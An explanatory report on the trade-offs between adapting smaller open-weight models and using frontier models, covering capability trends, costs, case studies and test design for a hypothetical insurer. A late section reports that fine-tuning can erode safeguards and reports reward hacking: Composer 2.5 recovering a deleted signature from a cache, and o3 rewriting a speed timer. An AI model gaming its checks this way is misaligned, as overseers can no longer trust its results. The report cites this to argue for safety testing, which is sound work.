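*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent should have a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, but that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

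In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they could handle. Mozilla calculated that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model could. It calculated a shorter doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months, so the gap would shrink if both trends continued.

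The effect on a job depends on its length. Mozilla puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The table applies Mozilla's ratio of 1.74 and assumes a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of work.

| Length of task | Closed model succeeds (%) | Open-weight model succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97 | 95 |
| 2 hours | 89 | 82 |
| 12 hours | 50 | 30 |

An insurer whose claims take an adjuster half an hour would see little difference between the closed and open-weight models. A model fails about half the time on tasks near its 50% horizon, which weakens Mozilla's broader suggestion that either model can do the job if it takes less than eight hours. On the same assumption, requiring a 99% success rate would limit the closed model to tasks of about ten minutes and the open-weight model to about six.

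These figures are rough, and the trend is more reliable than the number of hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

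Direct measurements of open-weight models are also scarce. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* noted that METR's latest result for a Chinese model was for Kimi K2 in November 2025, with a time horizon of 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The post warns that METR runs such models through outside providers, whose faults may lower the scores.

Open-weight models' lag is weak evidence that size limits quality, because the best of them are already very large. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 was nearly level with an earlier version of OpenAI's Sol on Terminal-Bench. It was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5 on expert-graded professional work, so Fable's answer would win about 63% of the time.

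### Hard reasoning

When a model stops improving on hard problems during training, it may have reached its limit, or it may have run out of useful problems. *Frontier Learning* (2026) compared ways of choosing training problems for small models on artificial puzzles. With the usual methods, the models stopped improving after about 200 training steps and scored no more than 18.2% on the hardest puzzles. Choosing problems at the edge of the model's current ability raised the score to 47.2%, and it was still rising when training ended. An organisation that stopped at step 200 could have wrongly concluded that the model was too small.

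The same caution applies to the small Llama student that learned little from traces on harder mathematics, since Meta's own version of that model scored three times as high.

Some evidence suggests that model size does set a ceiling. Advice from Claude Opus 4.5 did not improve Haiku 4.5's performance on word puzzles and competition mathematics, although Haiku had plenty of room to improve. Researchers still disagree about how often reinforcement learning enables a model to solve problems it could never solve before.

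Size also still matters in mathematics, even though small models can now reach 94% on MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger model still had better odds of a right answer in the latest period, and that the effect of size was greater than on MMLU-Pro. When scores are close to 100%, a large difference in the odds amounts to only a few percentage points. Larger models are still ahead on the hardest problems at any given date, but the level a small model can reach keeps rising.

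### Unfamiliar cases

The best evidence on size and adaptation comes from *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026). Oh and Gobet trained 14 models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices, using a dataset of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. This resembles training a model to predict an adjuster's decisions. They varied model size, LoRA rank and the amount of data separately.

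Model size hardly mattered for predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments. Fine-tuning reduced the loss by an average of 0.188, while going from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B reduced it by only another 0.019. The small difference between sizes may partly reflect the randomness of people's choices, which no model could predict.

A higher LoRA rank could also make up for a smaller model. Qwen3-0.6B at rank 64 had a loss of 0.513, slightly better than the 0.516 of Qwen3-14B at rank 4. Matching an earlier 70-billion-parameter model took eight billion parameters at rank 4 but only 0.6 billion at rank 32. Testing only rank 4 would therefore have overstated the importance of model size.

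Larger models again had lower loss on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size reduced the loss.

| Model family | Familiar, before tuning | Familiar, after tuning | New, before tuning | New, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the larger models' advantage on familiar experiments but little of it on new ones. All 14 tuned models beat an untuned Qwen3-14B on the familiar experiments, while only three beat it on the new ones. An insurer that tested its model only on familiar claims would see little reason to pay for a larger one, and would learn that the larger model was better only after launching a new kind of policy.

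Other studies found similar results. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) tuned models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on Italian medical text. The tuned models improved on six datasets outside the training data, but much less than on datasets used in training, and they still performed worse than an untuned Qwen3-32B with four examples in its prompt.

Tuning can also weaken skills that it doesn't train. In *TurtleAI* (2026), models tuned to write programs that reproduce drawings became worse at ordinary programming, and a 7-billion-parameter model declined more than a 72-billion-parameter one. Tuning a small model is therefore riskier than tuning a large one if an organisation also uses the model for other work.

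### When a ceiling matters

A ceiling on a model's ability doesn't matter for tasks that fall below it. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) compares language models to airliners, which stopped getting faster after the 1960s because supersonic travel was too expensive for the time it saved. He describes asking Claude Fable to fix a small fault in a web page. It built its own system for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. He thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better. This is only an anecdote, but the idea is plausible for routine work.

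Raffel's argument is less convincing when most of the value comes from handling unusual cases. Suppose an insurer's tuned model gets 95% of familiar claims and 60% of unfamiliar ones right, while a frontier model gets 90% and 80%. The tuned model does better overall as long as unfamiliar claims make up less than 20% of the total. If unfamiliar claims are also the largest, the insurer might prefer the frontier model even when they make up much less than 20%. Whether Raffel is right about a particular job depends on the model, the mix of cases and the consequences of mistakes.

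### An experiment that would separate the causes

Most comparisons of model size change other things too. For example, when Cursor moved from Composer 2.5 to a larger model, the data and computing power also changed. To separate the causes, researchers would need models of several sizes from one family, pretrained on the same text. They would also need versions of the same size with different amounts of pretraining, because otherwise the larger models would always have received more computation.

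They would then adapt each model to the same job with increasing numbers of examples, using a harness that suits the model and enough LoRA capacity and training time that neither limits its performance. Each combination of model and number of examples would need several training runs, to show how much of the difference in results is due to chance. They should test the models on familiar, unfamiliar and long cases, and report results for one attempt and for many.

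For each size, the researchers could fit the formula

error = *F* + *cD*^(−*b*),

where *D* is now the number of training examples and *F* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The table gives an invented example.

| Training examples | Smaller model's errors (%) | Larger model's errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| 2,000 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| 8,000 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| 32,000 | 9.5 | 5.3 |

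Each fourfold increase in data halves the gap between a model's error rate and its minimum, which is 8% for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one. Size therefore sets a ceiling in this example, but the ceiling doesn't matter to an insurer that can accept 10% errors, because the smaller model reaches that rate with 32,000 examples. For an insurer that needs 5%, the smaller model will never be good enough, however much data it has. If the two minimums were equal, the smaller model would only need more data to match the larger one.

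Oh and Gobet came closest to this design, but their largest model had 14 billion parameters and their task was predicting choices in psychology experiments. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on long professional tasks with models near the frontier. The cost of pretraining a family of very large models is an obvious obstacle. An insurer could run a smaller version by tuning two sizes of one open-weight family on a quarter, half and all of its labelled claims. If the performance gap between the two sizes shrinks towards zero as the data grows, even on unfamiliar claims, more labels are probably a better investment than a larger model.

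## What adaptation costs and how long its advantage lasts

More labels or better training may close the gap, but an organisation has to pay for most of this before the model does any useful work. The benefit comes one task at a time and ends when a general model can do the job as well for the same price.

### The costs

Training can be the cheapest part of adaptation. Snorkel's small financial model cost less than $500 per training run, but large projects cost far more. Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 chips for two months, which is about 216,000 chip-hours, or roughly $1.1 million at an assumed $5 an hour.

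Before training, experts have to label examples. If the job has many steps, engineers also have to build a training environment and a reward that the model can't easily exploit. After training, experts mark the model's work on a separate test set. Salaries add to the cost at every stage, because staff have to clean the labels, investigate strange results and repeat failed runs.

Serving, or running the finished model for its users, is a continuing cost. A hosting company may charge by the token, so light use costs little. But renting a server with eight chips costs about $29,000 a month at $5 per chip-hour, even if the server sits idle. The organisation also has to retrain the model when its rules change or it moves to a better base model.

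The table gives invented costs for an insurer that trains an open-weight model to settle claims and pays a hosting company to run it.

| Initial cost | Invented amount | Can the insurer reuse it with a later base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels (75 hours at $40) | $3,000 | Yes, until its rules change |
| Practice environment and reward | $25,000 | Yes |
| Test set and marking | $7,000 | The test set, but not the marking |
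| Training runs | $5,000 | No |
| Engineering staff | $60,000 | Partly, as software and experience |
| Total | $100,000 | |

### The break-even condition

Adaptation pays for itself if

*F* < *n* × *s* × *m*,

where *F* is the fixed cost, *n* is the number of tasks per month, *s* is the saving per task and *m* is the number of months before the adapted model loses its advantage. Monitoring, fresh labels and repeated tests reduce the saving. If this upkeep costs *u* per month, the condition becomes

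*F* < (*ns* − *u*) × *m*.

Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per claim, the adapted model does equally good work for 10 cents, and its upkeep costs $5,000 a month. These figures are also invented.

| | Low volume | High volume |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per month | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Monthly saving on model use | $1,800 | $45,000 |
| Monthly result after upkeep | −$3,200 | +$40,000 |
| Time to recover $100,000 | Never | 2.5 months |
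| Result after one year | −$138,400 | +$380,000 |

This insurer would need about 14,800 claims a month to break even within a year. At 2,000 claims, its whole bill for the frontier model is only $2,000 a month, so no saving on model use could justify the project.

The saving per task should include people's time. If each of the adapted model's drafts saved a $40-an-hour adjuster one minute, the saving would rise by 67 cents per claim. This part of the saving doesn't shrink when tokens get cheaper, but it disappears once general models write equally good drafts.

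### How fast prices fall

The calculation above assumes that the frontier model's quality will still cost $1 per claim in a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

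If an adapted model is *A* times cheaper than a general one, and the cost of the general model's quality falls *R*-fold a year, the price advantage lasts

12 × ln *A* / ln *R* months.

Bridgewater's tuned model cost 13.8 times less to run than the best frontier model in its study. With *R* at 13, the general decline in prices would cancel that advantage in just over 12 months.

The actual time could be much shorter or longer, because prices fall fastest when a level of performance has just been reached. Roodman and Bye estimate that the annual decline is 75-fold at first and 4.7-fold two years later. Bridgewater's advantage would last about seven months at the first rate and 20 months at the second. The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold for one mathematics test and 3.2-fold for another.

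*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) addressed a different question and found a much slower decline. Zhu used 21,024 list prices and a general ability score for each model to estimate how the price of a given level of ability changed across the whole market. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%, but it did not fall in the last seven months of that period. The data did not establish a decline in the cost of a completed task. Zhu also notes that the data include too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

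Epoch AI's figure is closer to what a buyer could save by always moving to the cheapest adequate model, and Zhu's is closer to the change in typical prices. Buyers have to switch to get either reduction, because the list price of the same model from the same provider fell by only about 7% a year. An organisation also has to retest its prompts and software each time it switches.

The choice of estimate makes a large difference to the high-volume insurer. The table assumes that prices fall smoothly and that the insurer drops its adapted model once the monthly saving no longer covers the upkeep.

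| Fall in the price of general models | Months of use in the first year | Result for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | +$380,000 |
| 40% a year | 12 | +$250,000 |
| 13-fold a year | 7.5 | +$12,000 |

### Why the price trend is only a rough guide

Adapted models get cheaper too, because an organisation can retrain on a newer, more efficient base model. It may keep the same percentage advantage, but it saves less per task as prices fall. A model that is 13.8 times cheaper saves 93 cents on a task that would otherwise cost $1, but only 7 cents on one that would otherwise cost 8 cents. Unless the organisation's volume grows, each new round of training has to be much cheaper than the last to pay for itself.

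Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of how well a model will do specialised work. A new model that matched GPT-5.5 on science questions at a thirteenth of the price would not necessarily match it on Bridgewater's documents. Even if it did, it would still be less accurate than the tuned model, which beat GPT-5.5. As a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article points out, finished work also requires retries, checks and human approval, and the cost of those will probably fall more slowly.

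OpenAI's recent models show how quickly the cost of reaching a given general score can fall. GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched its general score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cost per task therefore fell about 6.7-fold in 11 weeks, compared with the 1.7-fold fall that a steady 13-fold yearly rate would have produced.

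But Astra was an expensive starting point. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored no higher on the general index than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost 60% less per token. Most of the fall in cost had also happened by the end of September. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below Astra and cost $0.72 per task, compared with Astra's $3.26.

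GPT-6.2 Sol had a higher general score than GPT-6.1 Sol but scored three points lower on the firm's coding index, mainly because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code. An insurer that upgraded because of the general score could end up with cheaper letters that omit a policy exclusion.

### BloombergGPT

General models can also overtake a specialist on quality. In March 2023, *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) described a model with 50 billion parameters that the financial data company Bloomberg had trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. The final run took 512 Nvidia A100 chips about 53 days, or some 650,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.3 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

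Wu and colleagues argued that general models could not replace specialised ones, and BloombergGPT clearly beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. But OpenAI released GPT-4 that same month. A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on public tests. The table's last column shows results for small models trained on labelled examples of each task. The figures are F1 scores, except for the last row, which shows accuracy.

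| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on four of five tasks, with a 33-point lead on the questions that require calculation. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater size may explain this. Size can't be the whole explanation, because BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion parameters, did worse than BloombergGPT on all five tasks.

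The source of BloombergGPT's data probably mattered as well. About four-fifths of its financial text came from the web, where developers of general models could also collect it. Bloomberg's own news and analysis supplied only 0.7% of the training tokens. The company had paid for an early lead in broad financial knowledge, which a larger general model can easily match.

The small models held up much better against GPT-4, clearly beating it on the headline and name-finding tests and nearly tying with it on both sentiment tests. But they were very narrow. The model that scored 83 at finding names was trained on agreements similar to those in the test, and a version trained on general news scored 17. These public tests also exclude Bloomberg's internal tasks, where BloombergGPT may have kept more of its lead.

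### Harvey's first legal model

Harvey's experience was similar. When it introduced a test of legal work in August 2024, it said that its proprietary models "significantly outperform publicly available LLMs" (*Introducing BigLaw Bench*, 2024). General models then improved quickly. Google (2025) reported a score of 85.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in May 2025, and GPT-5 reached 89.2% that August, according to Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025). Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores rose from about 60% in 2024 to 90% in late 2025.

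*Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, by the business research firm Sacra, lists four general models that beat Harvey's custom model on Harvey's own test: Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Harvey abandoned its model and built a system that uses different companies' models for document analysis, research and drafting. According to Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*, the general models overtook Harvey's in mid-2025, less than a year after Harvey had announced its lead.

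Sacra concludes that owning a specialised legal model had stopped mattering. That was reasonable in 2025, but general models were already scoring 90% on the test, so a specialist could lead by ten points at most. Harvey's later Legal Agent Benchmark is much harder, and the company resumed training its own models in 2026. Its new lead may not last either. When Artificial Analysis ran this benchmark, Claude Fable 5 met every rubric item on 14.2% of tasks, almost twice the 7.5% of the next best models.

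### What a later general model can't absorb

Defenders of adaptation can reply that neither company's first model relied mainly on private judgement, and that a later general model can't learn such judgement from public text. Bridgewater's results support the second claim, since a newer GPT model did hardly better than an older one on its investors' judgements.

The Preply project is a reason not to rely on this too much, because a newer general model closed more than half of the gap there without any of Preply's labels. Part of a specialist's lead may come from applying written standards more carefully, which general models keep getting better at, so the part that comes from unwritten decisions should last longer.

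When a better base model appears, an organisation can reuse its labels, practice environment and tests, but not its LoRA matrices, because their values only work with the parameters of the model they were trained on. SpaceXAI and Cursor reused Cursor's data in this way for Grok 4.5.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how old specialist models compare with new base models. The team had GPT-4o insert errors, such as contradictory figures or impossible dates, into Chinese financial documents and tested whether other models could find them. DianJin-R1 and Fin-R1 are finance models that other developers built from Qwen2.5-7B.

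| Model | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 |
| Fin-R1 | 3.2 |
| DianJin-R1 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-14B trained to find errors | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.3 |

The newer general models easily beat both finance models. But without reasoning, Qwen3-8B was barely ahead of DianJin-R1, so most of Qwen3-8B's lead seems to come from better general reasoning. An organisation can get that kind of improvement just by adopting a newer base model.

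Training on the task still added 10.7 points to Qwen3-14B, enough to overtake GPT-4o, and barely changed the model's results on other financial tasks. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues created the training data and the test by the same method, and the model could have learned how GPT-4o tends to insert errors. No one had trained the two finance models to find errors, either. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer moved the same data from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but they suggest that a stronger base model and training on the task can both help.

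A second round of training would cost the insurer less because it already has the labels, environment and test set. If that round costs $20,000, and prices and upkeep stay the same, the insurer would need about 7,400 claims a month to break even within a year, half as many as in the first round.

### Adapting now or waiting

Waiting avoids the fixed cost, but the organisation gives up any savings in the meantime. If general prices fall by 40% a year, the insurer with 50,000 claims a month would lose about $205,000 in savings by waiting six months. If they fall 13-fold a year, adapting immediately roughly breaks even. An insurer of this size therefore risks little by adapting now, provided the adapted model matches the frontier model.

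At 25,000 claims a month, adaptation would gain about $45,000 in the first year at the slower rate of decline and lose about $60,000 at the faster one. Because the forecasts differ so widely, waiting would be sensible unless better accuracy is worth a lot to this insurer.

An organisation can also pay for the labels and the test set now and postpone the training. In the invented budget, these cost $10,000 of the $100,000. The insurer can immediately use the labels to improve a general model's instructions, and use the test set to check whether each new release still falls short. If a release does the job well enough, the insurer saves the remaining $90,000. Otherwise, it can train the best base model available at that point, with the labels and the test set already prepared.

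## Choosing, testing and deploying a method now

Labels and a test set are useful before training begins because they can show which method a job needs. An organisation that starts with fine-tuning may spend months teaching a model what one more document in the prompt would have supplied.

### Setting up the comparison

The first step is to collect real cases with agreed answers. Suppose the insurer picks 700 recent water damage claims. Two senior adjusters decide each claim separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The insurer should record how often the first two agree. If they agree on only 90% of claims, a model that matches the final decision on 90% of claims may already be as consistent as they are.

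The insurer puts 200 of the claims in a working set that anyone on the project can study and keeps the other 500 hidden until the end. It then tests the best frontier model and a mid-tier candidate on the working set, using the same harness and documents. Each model runs three times on each claim and is counted as right if at least two runs are right. With only one run per claim, a lucky result after a change could be mistaken for an improvement. In this invented example, the frontier model gets 178 claims right and the candidate gets 140.

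Someone who knows the job then reads the candidate's 60 failures and marks the step where each one went wrong. Some may not be the model's fault. For instance, an adjuster may have relied on a phone call that nobody recorded, in which case the insurer should replace the claim before continuing. The reviewer should look most closely at claims that both models get wrong.

### Four cheap tests

A model can fall short in facts, procedure, standards, reliability or reasoning. Four tests help tell these weaknesses apart, and each uses only the claims that are still unsolved.

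1. Supply the missing document. Paste the correct policy wording or report into the prompt by hand.
2. Supply the procedure. Have an adjuster write out the checks and standards for this kind of claim without giving away the answer.
3. Draw ten answers and see whether a right one appears.
4. Let a stronger model do the failing step, then have the candidate finish the job with that result.

| Test | Claims tested | Claims solved | What success points to |
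|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | 60 | 15 | Better retrieval |
| Procedure | 45 | 14 | Better instructions, a skill or fixed steps in the harness |
| Ten answers | 31 | 16 | Voting, a checker or reinforcement learning |
| Stronger model does one step | 15 | 11 | Routing that step, or training on good examples of it |

The ten-answer test can easily mislead when the only choice is to pay or refuse, because a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. The adjusters should therefore count an answer as right only if it also cites the correct clause and payment. If most of the ten are right, voting is enough. If only one or two are, the insurer needs a checker that can recognise right answers or training that makes them more common.

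None of the tests directly detects an unwritten standard. The best sign of one is that several adjusters agree on a claim but can't explain the rule they followed. Adding a few dozen of their past decisions to the prompt is a quick way to test whether examples help the model. If they do, fine-tuning on many more decisions will probably help further, as it did at Bridgewater.

In the example, documents and instructions alone fix 29 of the 60 failures. The insurer should rerun the whole working set with both changes, because new instructions can cause errors on claims that the model used to get right. If there are no new errors, the candidate now gets 169 claims right. The insurer should also test the frontier model with the same documents and instructions. If that model then gets 186 right, the candidate has closed 29 claims, or 63%, of the 46-claim gap between its original score and the frontier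 model's.

Many of the 16 unreliable claims might involve payment errors, which a program can catch by recalculating the total. Reinforcement learning would be worth considering only if the insurer handles enough claims to recover the cost. The 11 claims that needed a stronger model might all depend on how several clauses interact, so the harness could send any file with three or more relevant clauses to the frontier model. Training the candidate on the frontier model's answers instead would need the provider's permission. The last four claims go to an adjuster.

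### How large the test must be

Small tests can't measure small improvements. If a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, using separate samples of cases, each model needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

cases. For a rise from 80% to 85%, that is about 900, or roughly 1,000 with some allowance for cases that turn out to be unusable. A rise from 80% to 90% needs only about 200.

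Running both models on the same cases usually reduces the number, because cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the models differ in success on a share *d* of cases, and one leads by *δ* overall, the number needed is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

| Cases that only one model gets right | Cases needed to detect a five-point lead |
|---|---|
| 9% | 275 |
| 15% | 463 |
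| 29% | 903 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, in which case testing both on the same cases would not reduce the number of cases needed. Versions of one model tend to fail on many of the same cases, so the insurer's 500 locked claims should be enough to compare the candidate before and after a change.

Two systems may still differ in quality when a test finds no significant difference between them. Suppose the finished system gets 448 of the 500 locked claims right and the frontier model gets 455, with 45 claims that only one of them gets right. The frontier model leads by 1.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 points behind to 4 points ahead. The insurer should decide before the test whether it would accept a system that is 4 points worse.

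Measuring the rate of rare but serious mistakes takes even more test cases. If a model makes no wrongful refusals in 300 claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### Held-out data and the people who use the work

The locked claims should come from the most recent months. Related claims, such as several from one burst pipe in a block of flats, should all go on the same side of the split. Once the team has changed the system in response to the locked claims, those claims belong in the working set, and the next test needs new ones.

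The main result should be the all-pass rate, here the share of letters that could go out unchanged. Adjusters should also try the system before it goes live. They could review letters from both models without knowing which wrote each, and record whether they accepted, edited or rejected each letter and how long that took. The insurer should slip in a few letters with known errors, because a high acceptance rate means little if adjusters approve those too.

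The insurer should keep its test files in a format it controls. OpenAI scheduled its Evals testing tool to shut down on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to another product.

### Training services

Most training services now centre on open-weight models. With Tinker, the service that Bridgewater used, customers supply the data and the scoring method, and Thinking Machines runs the hardware. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, anyone can sign up, and the available models include the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking.

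In November, Thinking Machines Lab added a model of its own, described in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. It scored 25.4% on FrontierCode 2.0, above Kimi K3's 17.3% but only about half of Claude Fable 5.2's score.

A model can also do some of the tuning work. According to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B by itself in four hours and 17 minutes for $426. It wrote the tests, prepared the data and compared training recipes. Qwen3.5-4B's prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%. However, better prediction doesn't always mean better finished work, and the example came from Inkling's developer.

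Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a wider choice of methods. AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* lists Ergo, Amazon's Nova models and open-weight models such as Qwen, and training methods from ordinary fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. Customers keep the resulting models in their own accounts. AWS also has a more automated service that covers fewer models. *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* names only Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models.

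Closed models offer fewer options. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will also be unable to start new training jobs. A fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does, so fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027, even if they were trained only nine days earlier.

After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl wrote that businesses could still tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Buyers should check which versions those services cover, because a tuned older model may be worse than an untuned current one.

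### Hosting and licences

An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own servers, but its hardware limits which models it can use. Mozilla calculated in September that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. An organisation that hosts its own model would also have to obtain the security certifications that closed providers usually include.

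Renting from a hosting company is simpler, but hosts drop models. Doubleword's *Inkling* records that the company shut down its copy of the first Inkling model on 30 October 2026, about three and a half months after its release. Customers could still download the weights and run the model elsewhere. Users of a closed model don't have that option. For example, OpenAI announced in August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it would stop supplying Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

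DeepSeek V4 Pro uses the permissive MIT licence, and Thinking Machines planned to release Inkling 2 Small under Apache 2.0, which is also permissive. Kimi K3's licence allows modified versions, but according to The Next Web, a company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. An insurer that uses the model only for its own claims is less likely to need this agreement than Harvey, whose annual revenue is over $350 million.

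In the European Union, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes legally responsible for it as a provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rough threshold is a third of the computation used in the original training. Few organisations will come near that, though Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 appears to have far exceeded it.

### How far organisations have gone

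Open-weight models are already common among developers. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames the tools around the models, and the obstacles reported in the survey partly support this. Developers mentioned computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) more often than poor performance (17%), and 18% had difficulty with fine-tuning or other customisation.

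Usage data also supports this. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter makes it easy to switch to cheaper models, so its customers probably don't represent businesses in general.

Large companies have been more cautious. When Kulp (2026) interviewed executives in August for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, most were still experimenting. SmartBear, a software company, was working out where open-weight models would save money. Tanium, a cybersecurity company, found that Inkling matched closed models on some tasks, but the company had not yet decided how to govern its use. Smartsheet still preferred frontier models. The consulting firm PwC saw much interest among its clients but no use at scale. An economist at Ramp, which tracks business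 spending, described growth as "marginal but meaningful".

These figures don't show how many organisations have trained a model and kept it in use. The best-documented examples come from companies that sell AI products or from customers that a training service has chosen to advertise. On AWS's page, for example, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries reports that its version of Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, by 16 points at writing new code for its private software. Reddit reports that it is replacing several content moderation models with one.

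Kulp also quotes Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, who sees most interest from regulated businesses that need to keep data on their own systems and from companies with enough traffic for costs to matter. The insurer could belong to both groups.

### Weakened safeguards and reward exploitation

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public set of ordinary instructions raised the share of test requests that it gave harmful answers to from about 5% to about 32%. Fine-tuning it instead on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it obey almost any harmful instruction.

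The damage can also spread to unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The trained model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time on selected questions that had nothing to do with code. An insurer is unlikely to train on such data deliberately, but these results are a good reason to run the same safety tests before and after training. For a claims model, those tests should include requests for another customer's details and for help with a fraudulent claim.

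Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to earn the reward without doing the work, as Composer 2.5 did when it recovered a deleted function signature from a cache file. Frontier models have the same problem. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, in one case by rewriting the timer that measured its program's speed.

One defence is to score the model's approach as well as its result. For many of Inkling 2 Small's programming tasks, Thinking Machines Lab used a grading agent that examined how the model approached the problem, not only whether its code passed the tests.

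### Lost abilities and leaked data

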